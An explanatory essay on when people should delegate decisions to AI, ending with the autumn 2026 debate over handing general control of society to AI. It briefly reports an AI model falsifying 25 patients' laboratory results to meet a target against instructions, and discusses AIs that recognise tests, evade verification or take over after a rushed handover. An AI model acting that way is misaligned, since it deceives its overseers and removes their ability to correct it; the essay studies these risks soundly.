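Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared an AI's goals to an employment contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce a term if they can't check whether it was kept. People also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they know more. Designers leave gaps in an AI's goals for much the same reasons, so a flawed specification is normal and doesn't imply carelessness. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models.

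One premise of the argument from complexity, that every specification leaves something out, is therefore true of nearly every job. Firms and hospitals still function because something outside the contract supplies what it omits.

Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation with other employers, or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

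A rule about vases wouldn't solve this. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that programming a community's norms into a robot was as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The robot would have to predict, as the worker does, which actions the people around it would condemn, and count their condemnation against those actions.

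Language models can now largely predict how people would judge an action, but they are harder to penalize for acting wrongly. A model has no wages or career to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that outside penalties would work on machines. They hoped designers could build in something like guilt, a loss that the machine incurs whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. Training has a similar effect, but not reliably. The model that rewrote 25 patients' laboratory results to meet a recruitment target did so despite written instructions to recruit only eligible patients.

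So the comparison with employees only partly supports delegating to AI. An AI can usually work out the unwritten terms, but there are fewer ways to enforce them. Customers can sue the developer or go elsewhere, which gives the developer a reason to fix the model, but often only after the model has done some harm.

In the economics of contracts, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to weaken the reward for that part. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. By the same reasoning, a hospital that can't measure how well its AI treats very sick patients should perhaps not reward it for short waiting times at all.

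### When an imperfect agent is good enough

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) worked out when a person should delegate to an agent that may not share her values. She is uncertain about how close its values are to hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", meaning the options and situations it would encounter. She should delegate if she expects better results, by her own values, than if she decided for herself.

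Suppose she is considering whether to hand over every decision she might face. Let u be her utility, A a set of available acts, and B(A) the act that the agent would choose from it. Handing over everything makes sense if

E[u(B(A))] ≥ E[u(a)] for every set A and every act a in it,

where the expectations E are based on her own beliefs. If the agent certainly shares her values, this holds only if she trusts its beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect that too. If its values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the two must agree about much more. Once she has learned what the agent believes and wants, it must share every preference that she then has between one act and another. (The proof assumes that the agent knows its own mind and that the range of possible acts is rich enough.)

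The condition is strict because a single disagreement violates it. If in any situation the agent would choose one act and she, knowing all about the agent, would choose another, then some possible decision depends on that difference, and she would do better to keep that decision for herself.

If she delegates a narrower range of decisions, she can disagree with her adviser more and still safely leave them to him. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is as likely as not. Her adviser always puts the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she is sure he is far too cautious, because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. At a price of 90 cents, he would refuse the ticket even when he says 60%, while she would want to buy it because she would be sure of rain. But if she has to decide who will choose before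 she hears his forecast, she can safely let him, because he does better than she would at prices between 40 and 60 cents and equally well at any other price.

For decisions of a known kind, Herrmann and colleagues simplify each one to accepting or refusing a gamble. The expected loss, L, adds up the cost of accepting gambles that lose and refusing gambles that would have won, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. She should delegate if

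L(agent) ≤ L(self).

The agent may make some choices that she would deplore, as long as she would expect to lose more through her own mistakes. If the agent would face different gambles than she would, she must also count G, the expected gains from winning gambles that the decision-maker accepts. With S = L − G, the condition becomes S(agent) ≤ S(self), with each S calculated over the gambles that party would face.

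In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and averages 2 points. Bob learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box, but his values differ from hers. When the box is opened, he gets either 4 points more than Alice or 3 points fewer, with equal probability. If he learns that the box doesn't contain 8, the remaining amounts average −1, so Alice would want to leave it shut, but the 4 extra points can lead Bob to open it. With Bob deciding, Alice averages about 1.92 points, so she should keep the decision. If Bob shared her values, she would average 2.33.

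A smaller difference in values would not have hurt Alice. If Bob's bonus or penalty were always less than 1 point, it would never change his choice, and she would still average 2.33. Different values matter only when they lead to different choices, which they often don't in a narrow context.

Reach can also make up for some misalignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to better boxes. Alice averages 0.67 points on her own and would average 1.90 through Bob, so she would gain even if he kept one point for himself. But reach can also be a reason not to delegate, because an AI may be able to manipulate people in ways that no human adviser could, or end up in high-stakes negotiations that Alice would never have entered.

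### How much divergence is too much?

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the stakes. Suppose a person makes the right decision 70% of the time, and an AI does so 95% of the time when its values agree with hers. A right decision is worth 1 and an ordinary mistake 0. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the AI's values diverge from hers, and *c* the harm from each divergence. She does at least as well by delegating if 0.95(1 − d) − cd is at least 0.70, so *d* can be at most 0.25 / (0.95 + c).

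| Cost of each divergence | Highest rate at which delegation pays | Test cases without any divergence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 10 |
| 1 right decision | 13% | 22 |
| 10 right decisions | 2.3% | 130 |
| 50 right decisions | 0.49% | 610 |
| 1,000 right decisions | 0.025% | 12,000 |

The person still gains from delegating when the AI's values diverge from theirs in up to about a quarter of cases, provided a disagreement yields nothing rather than doing harm. If each disagreement does 50 times as much harm as a right decision does good, delegating helps only when they diverge in fewer than about one case in 200. The last column assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful for a system that has learned to please its graders.

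Complexity of value is a reason to expect *d* to be above zero, while fragility is a claim about *c*. When *c* is large, making the AI more competent helps little. At a cost of 50, raising its accuracy from 95% to 100% raises the tolerable rate only from 0.49% to 0.59%. Checking helps much more. If people catch nine out of ten divergences in time to prevent any cost, the tolerable rate rises to 4.2%, ignoring the cost of checking. Under a permanent handover, people could no longer correct the AI, so *c* might have no upper limit, and the tolerable rate would then fall to zero.

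### What people let their agents do

Few people do such calculations before they use an AI agent, but many limit the harm a mistake could do them. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They kept the first-person accounts and had GPT-5 mini label the main value at stake in each, the part of the agent involved, and whether the value had been met. This gave them 73,093 posts to analyse. Six people checked the labels on a sample of 400.

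The agent had met the value at stake in 54.6% of posts. The share was 77.3% for posts about what the agent could do on its own, but 44.4% for posts about what it could access. The share was lowest where users described the burdens of delegating, at 29.4% when the main outcome was the work of supervising the agent and 10.7% when it was exposure to risk.

Before starting an agent, users often protected their values by setting limits on what it could spend, what it could access, and when it had to ask. One user let an agent handle outreach under a single rule: "nothing sends without a human". Another ran an agent on a rented server so it couldn't access private files. Such limits took little attention once set. Users were much less happy when an agent stopped mid-task to ask about something they had already approved, or asked on a screen nobody was watching.

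These users delegated without first writing out everything they cared about. But many who liked the results went on to give the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. If supervision is what people like least about delegation, they may loosen their limits over time. Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, and early adopters who post on Reddit are not typical users. Users can also report only the violations they notice.

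### Deciding for someone who can't

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision in which mistakes are much harder to undo. They asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI to decide whether doctors should try to resuscitate them if they could no longer speak for themselves. Relatives usually make such decisions and misjudge what the patient wanted in about a third of cases.

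In four workshops, participants told a prototype built on GPT-4o which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having weeks to live while the family argued. In each, they made their own choice, read the AI's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. The AI used their feedback in the next round.

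Participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. However, only 56 of the recommendations matched what the participant had just chosen. For the other nine recommendations they accepted, people agreed to the opposite of their own choice after reading the AI's reasons. Recommending resuscitation to every participant in the two scenarios with the better outlook, and advising everyone against it in the other three, would have matched 53 of their choices. So the high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the AI had learned what each person valued.

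The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The AI may have reminded people of something they cared about or talked them out of it. Perhaps some of these were hard choices in Chang's sense, and the participants settled them only as they read. One woman said the AI gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", while a man complained that it was too agreeable to help him think.

Participants also disagreed about how much authority the AI should have. They imagined it as an aid to working out their wishes, a teaching tool, a legal proxy, or a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. One woman would have trusted it over doctors, and over relatives who might want to keep her alive no matter what. Another participant thought the decision too painful to leave to a machine. Nobody in the study was making a real decision about their own death, and Sim and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios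 were simple and that each person attended only one session.

### Checking, undoing and answering for it

Tomašev and colleagues propose general rules for deciding what an agent may do. People should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, they should keep dividing the task until each part can be checked. An agent may have standing permission for routine, reversible work. In fields such as healthcare, it should get access only for the current task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If a step fails, the system can give it to another agent if the step is reversible, but must stop or call a human if it is critical and irreversible.

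They also want it to be clear who is responsible for the result. A user's assistant may pass work to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third that the user has never heard of. At set points along the chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. Since an AI has no money of its own, a company or an insurer would presumably have to cover that liability.

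These rules work well for a booking agent. The resuscitation decision fails nearly all of them, because it is subjective, a wrong refusal is irreversible, and the one person who could check the result is unconscious. Dividing a task can also hide problems that only appear across many decisions. Each referral by the hospital's AI might look defensible to the doctor who checks it, while over a year the hospital stops treating its sickest patients, so someone has to check the overall pattern as well as each referral.

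Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that anybody is in control. People who get too many requests start approving them without reading, which would fit the OpenClaw users' irritation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They warn against including a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame, when that person has no real power over the outcome.

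### Many small delegations

People could gradually lose control even if each delegation passed all these tests. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, count using AI as delegation only if a person bases an important decision on its answer with little checking, comparison or thought of her own. Asking a chatbot for background information isn't delegation under this definition.

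One danger is that people's decisions become more alike. If two doctors are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of each other, they are both wrong only 9% of the time. If two chatbots run on the same model and it is wrong 15% of the time, they will nearly always be wrong together, so asking the second adds almost nothing. The chatbot is therefore better for someone who asks only once, but worse for people who rely on second opinions. Controlled studies of creative work have found a similar pattern, in which AI can improve each person's writing while making different people's writing more similar.

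People may also absorb values from the advice. A chatbot that helps a user decide whether to leave her job has to weigh money against time with her family, and she may mistake its weighting for neutral information. Across millions of users, a few developers could shift what a population cares about without anyone deciding that they should. Later models would then learn from people whose values earlier models had influenced. Developers can filter AI-written text out of training data, but that wouldn't recover what people would have thought without AI.

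This exposes a gap in Herrmann and colleagues' decision model, which evaluates delegation using the values a person has when she delegates. If the agent's advice gradually changes those values to match its own, its decisions will look better to her each year, even if they would have appalled her at the start. People's values also change for good reasons, so growing agreement doesn't prove manipulation, but it isn't straightforward evidence that the agent was right either.

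Loss of skill has a similar effect. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who leave routine work to AI may lose the experience they need to handle difficult cases. Suppose that, in the break-even calculation, a person decides rightly only 60% of the time after some years of delegating, down from 70%. If divergences do no extra harm, the tolerable rate rises from 26% to 37%. Delegation looks more attractive because the person has become worse at deciding, even though the AI hasn't improved. She could still take her decisions back, but she would have more to lose by doing so.

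Oversight can become nominal in much the same way. The AI describes the situation, lists the options and marks one as the default, and an official approves it. She can formally refuse, but may lack the time, information or incentive to do so. A government could hand over control this way one office at a time, without ever voting to do it.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are cautious about how much of this has happened, since most studies measure whether people are willing to consult AI, or say they do, not whether they follow its advice without checking. Using a variety of models, or models that adapt to each user, might also keep people's decisions from converging.

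They add that delegation has to be compared with how people would otherwise decide, and that the answer may differ between groups. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for a good lawyer but still help someone who can't afford one. The break-even calculation favored human decisions because it assumed that people's mistakes never did more harm than a missed opportunity. If the person also makes a disastrous decision in 0.5% of cases, each doing 50 times as much harm as a right decision does good, her average falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Delegation is then better on average up to a divergence rate of about 1%, twice the earlier limit. In the resuscitation study, six of the 15 participants could name nobody they trusted to decide for them. Their realistic alternative to an AI may be a public guardian who has never met them.

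## Autumn 2026: The dispute over handing general control to AI

In autumn 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether a society should deliberately give up control to AI, something it might also do unintentionally, one office at a time. AI safety researchers had discussed the idea of a deliberate handover among themselves for years. By the end of November, investors, newspapers and the heads of several large AI companies had taken sides.

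### How the argument became public

In October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a case for handover in an essay called "Against Against Handover". His definition, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports it in *AI*, distinguishes two views that critics often treat as one. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer. Handoverism gives priority to human interests, but holds that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve them. Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, but he finds handoverism plausible.

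The word spread quickly in November. Teslo published *Handing over humanity* on the 11th, after three weeks in San Francisco. She estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that a larger share of core staff inside them does. Her estimate is a newcomer's impression, though others have repeated it widely. On the 16th the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote on X that it was "critically important" for everyone thinking about AI to learn the term.

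### Five versions of handover

Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh lists in order: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Alexander seems to favour the last. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

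The other four names come from human institutions, which give a rough idea of what people could still overrule.

| Version | What the name refers to | What people could overrule if the AI had the same powers |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Turkey's army, which saw itself as guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 | Ordinary policy, but not the guardian's view that a founding principle is in danger |
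| President Claude | A head of government, here one of Anthropic's models | A great deal, as long as courts, legislators and voters keep their powers |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature, here made up of benevolent AIs | Little, unless people can elect and dismiss its members |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state of libertarian theory, which only protects people from violence, theft and fraud | Nearly everything in daily life, but not the watchman's use of force |
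| God | An all-powerful ruler | Nothing, unless the AI allows it |

On this reading, the Night Watchman would have far fewer duties than President Claude but would be much harder to remove, because it would control the police and the army. A president who misses something people care about can lose the next election, so the argument from complexity counts more heavily against the Watchman.

The case for the milder versions is easiest to see if we think of the state as a provider of services. Hardly anybody minds whether a person or a machine renews their passport. If a machine can also assess taxes and plan bus routes better than officials, a defender of handover can fairly ask where automation should stop. A government could automate a great deal and still reasonably stop at the services that determine who runs the others, such as counting votes, judging disputes over power and commanding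 the police.

### Handover in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think should happen, and stress that it is not a prediction. Teslo calls it the most concrete account of handover. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI companies have to publish their research. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival country could easily seize them, so that both would lose their computing power if the agreement collapsed.

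For most of that period, people can undo what they have done. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they hand control to the AIs only once they are certain the AIs are fully aligned. This step appears in an epilogue because it is so speculative. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo also called for democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent AIs should have. He put the odds of humanity achieving such a future at roughly 25–30%.

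A draft supplement to the scenario covers a less favorable case, where a responsible company is only one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that this company would pause when its AIs became capable enough to take over the work, and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy before letting them manage the development of their successors. The AIs could be imperfect as long as they were in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning aligned, wise and competent enough to make each later generation better in those respects.

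The risk of passing on bad values through a chain of AIs depends heavily on whether each generation is more reliable than the last. If every generation has a 1% chance of passing on seriously worse values, a chain of fifty generations has about a 60% chance of avoiding that error. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the chance is about 98%. Nobody knows which pattern real AIs would follow. If the risk does halve each time, people can start with an imperfect AI, but they still have to rely on each AI in the chain to judge what counts as an improvement in values.

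### The critics

The first of the autumn's main attacks concerned the people who would hand over control. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. For example, someone who cares only about total happiness, and expects that cosmos to contain a thousand times as much of it as a human future, should accept a 99% chance of extinction for a 1% chance of creating it.

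The complexity of values plays an unusual role here, because the builders themselves hold the overly simple theory. Their AI could share their values exactly and still do something most people would hate. But the calculation applies only to those who hold the theory without reservations and act on it. Many people who find utilitarianism attractive also give weight to promises, or to the possibility that they are mistaken.

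Teslo objects even to the outcomes that supporters of a handover hope for. One AI developer told her that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction people no longer decide, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could determine whether an AI was benevolent. This is a separate problem from consent, because people could vote for an AI that nobody had tested properly, and a benevolent AI could take power without anyone's consent.

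In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in *Time* on 1 December, Marshall (2026) warned that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society. Sovereignty usually means final authority, including authority over who makes the other decisions. A people remains sovereign whether it appoints foolish ministers or clever machines, as long as it can remove them. On this view, giving up that authority would be a loss even if every decision improved.

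In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) gives a smaller example. A friend of his, who had never attempted a software-assisted run of the video game Pokémon Blue, asked Claude to improve the record for completing the game that way. After a couple of days of prompting, he had a world record. The record is real, but it's hard to say what he achieved. Some goods consist in doing something oneself, and even a very kind ruler can't provide them by doing it better.

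### Where the companies stand

On 25 November Axios reported that executives at rival companies objected to a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also ruled out giving up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report.

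Amodei's main complaint was that the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He favours a good deal of the latter. He compared AI government with autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently.

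In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh lists Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". Zhou mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that referred to "utopia ruled by God in a box". Amodei predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to humans, and he did not address such earlier remarks in his reply.

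None of this shows that the denial was insincere. Amodei didn't say in his prediction that he would welcome the result, and Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz also doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Amodei's private hopes probably matter less than how much Anthropic automates. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei said on 25 November that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be.

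Other leaders have rejected handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a conference in November, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay" with one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed what the policy writer Dean Ball calls a "silent consensus" in favour of handover. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

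### Is there another plan?

Mowshowitz accepts that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but complains that they have nothing better to offer. He sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan". He says every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either leads to something worse or is too unstable to last.

He quotes a remark by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, that suggests why human control might be unstable. roon writes that for decades the best predictor of an organisation's success has been its willingness to work with "the future of the machine world", and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to that world whatever goals they start with. If that continues, a company whose managers insist on reading every proposal will lose business to one whose managers don't. The same pressure could act on armies and governments.

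Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, makes the most detailed case for keeping control among those Mowshowitz discusses. Under his plan, people would use AIs to monitor and restrain other AIs. Aligned systems would have to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak believes people will quickly lose control if AI continues on its present path. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent but points out that the plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

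The supplement to *AI 2040* mentions enhancing human beings as another possible solution. The main option is whole brain emulation, in which a computer would run a working copy of a human mind at the speed of an AI. The supplement guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AIs, and perhaps trillions of dollars. It considers this option almost hopeless for a company in a close race.

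So Mowshowitz's claim holds up fairly well, since the known alternatives all need time that a race would not allow. But his own preferred option, a ban on superintelligence, has a similar weakness. *AI 2040* prefers a slowdown to a permanent ban partly because treaties don't last, and it cites the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow that fell apart after thirty years. A ban on superintelligence would have to last much longer than that, or at least until someone found a better plan.

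### Four objections

Critics make four objections to handing general control to AI: the AI's values would be wrong, nobody could verify that they were right, people could not undo the transfer, and people are entitled to govern themselves even if an AI would do it better. To see how far each objection depends on the complexity of human values, we can imagine that one sentence stated everything people care about.

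The worry about wrong values would then be much weaker. Designers could write the sentence down without omitting anything, and any disagreement about what it should say would be settled. But training might still produce an AI that understood the sentence and pursued high ratings instead. Experiments on language models have repeatedly found such gaps between what a model knows and how it acts, and a shorter description of the goal would not close them.

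Verification would also become easier, because testers would know exactly what to look for. They still couldn't be sure that the AI would behave the same way once it had power. Suppose people initially think an AI is equally likely to have good or bad values, and that an AI with good values always passes their tests. If one with bad values passes only 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good values to about 99%. If it can recognise a test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 53%. This calculation doesn't depend on how many values people have.

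Irreversibility is mainly a reason to take the other objections more seriously. People who were certain that an AI had the right values and would keep them would have little practical need for a way to remove it. Complex values make that certainty harder to reach, and they make people more likely to notice later that they forgot to mention something. But even people with simple values would want to be able to stop an AI that had gone wrong.

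People's claim to govern themselves doesn't depend on their values being complex. If they cared only about running their own affairs, their values would be simple and they would have every reason to refuse a handover, though people who cared only about pleasure might gladly accept one. What matters here is which values people have, and whether they have a right to govern themselves regardless of how much they value it. Many of us think that an adult may manage her own money even if her bank would do it better, and that she keeps this right even if money bores her.

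Only part of the first objection therefore depends on the complexity of human values, though complexity strengthens the second and third. Someone could reject Yudkowsky's thesis entirely and still oppose handing general control to AI.

### What "fully aligned" assumes

Defenders can reply that a fully aligned AI would know our values better than any formula could state them. This fully answers the first objection, that nobody can write those values down, but only because "fully aligned" already means that the AI has the right values and acts on them. The phrase doesn't specify whose values they are, so Hendrycks's utilitarians could build an AI that was fully aligned with them. It also doesn't specify whether the AI should serve what people want now or what they would want after reflection.

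Alexander would require people to determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but this doesn't help them verify that it is. Satisfaction measures confidence, which a persuasive AI could raise without having better values. *AI 2040* requires certainty, which is stricter, but people can be certain that an AI is aligned when it isn't.

Even short lists of rules run into this difficulty. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, a commenter pointed out that the plan treats defining torture and slavery as a hard problem that superintelligent AI could help with. To define torture precisely, someone might first have to decide which experiences count as negative. Someone replied that AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems. They may well be, but if people let the AI decide what counts as slavery, they can no longer use a ban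 on slavery to check what the AI does.

It is also odd to ask a fully aligned AI to rule. If people want to govern themselves, the AI would know this and might respond to being given control by calling an election and giving up power. Its makers would then have taken an enormous risk to return to the arrangement they started with.

A defender could answer that the AI might do something useful first, such as stopping hostile AIs or engineered diseases that people couldn't stop on their own. That is a serious argument for an emergency government with an end date. The Roman Republic appointed dictators on similar terms, normally for up to six months. This worked for centuries while the dictators stepped down, until Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life.

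### Freedom under an AI government

Another reply is that an AI government could leave people free to live as they choose. Supporters often point to Iain M. Banks's "Culture" novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilisation of great abundance and humans live more or less as they like. Such a government would partly answer the objection about wrong values, since an AI that leaves most choices to individuals doesn't have to know what is best for each of them. It would still have to decide where one person's freedom ends and another's begins, and whether parents may raise their children however they please.

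Personal freedom is also different from political power. A foreign worker in a rich, well-run city may be able to choose her job, her friends and her religion but have no vote. Many people willingly accept those terms. But she chose to move there and can usually go home, whereas under a worldwide handover there would be nowhere else to go. Children born later would also live under an arrangement that only their parents had accepted.

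A vote every ten years on whether to keep the AI in office would meet much of this objection, provided that people could form their own opinions before voting and carry on without the AI if they rejected it. The arrangement would then count as limited delegation, even though the AI ran nearly everything between votes. Critics of handover would have less reason to oppose it, and defenders of handover would lose little unless they thought people would vote unwisely.

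### Human rulers and the pressure to compete

Defenders of handing control to AI can fairly reply that voters can't verify a human candidate's motives either, and that nobody's values are exactly right. This weakens the objections about verification and wrong values, but not the one about irreversibility. Human rulers age, quarrel and depend on thousands of people who may refuse to carry out their orders, so even dictatorships usually end. The reply also doesn't justify denying people self-government, since bad human rulers are as much a reason for better elections as for an AI ruler.

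The reply is much stronger when the realistic alternative to rule by AI is rule by very few people. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that if a company succeeds in aligning its AIs, a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. People who speak of "human control" may mean control by all of humanity, but they could end up with control by this tiny group. Some of us might reasonably prefer rule by an AI with broad human sympathies to rule by a chief executive with an obedient AI. The democratic processes Amodei insists on would prevent both, if governments could enforce them.

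The last reply is that competition may force the transfer anyway. This is a prediction about what people will do, so it can't show that handover would be good or that people have no right to refuse. At most, it shows that refusing would have serious drawbacks. It also conflicts with the promise of a fully aligned AI. If rivals are only months behind, nobody has time for thorough testing, and control goes to whichever system is ready first. The draft supplement to *AI 2040* says that under its own plan for a company with a short lead, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

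People also disagree about how much choice competition leaves them. In another essay, "Against SURA", Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees should simply stop work and raise the alarm. He wants to leave room for careful companies to build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the plan of people who openly want to dominate. He argues that both groups believe they are the good guys and must therefore build the AI first.

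A company could also stop for a while to see whether others follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that it halt its most advanced training, move the staff to alignment research and products, and resume if its rivals carry on. The company would give up much less than if it left the race for good. Irving concedes that it would have to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually act on. A government that could inspect every company would make that evidence less ambiguous. Even without one, his proposal shows that a company has options besides staying in the race and leaving it for good.

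Competition may in any case produce a handover that nobody decides on. The *AI 2040* supplement predicts that companies will keep humans nominally in charge until the humans are too slow to follow events. It says a deliberate handoff, after careful measurement, would be safer. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have already automated. Such reports would be useful to both sides, since people can't approve or refuse a handover without knowing how far it has gone.
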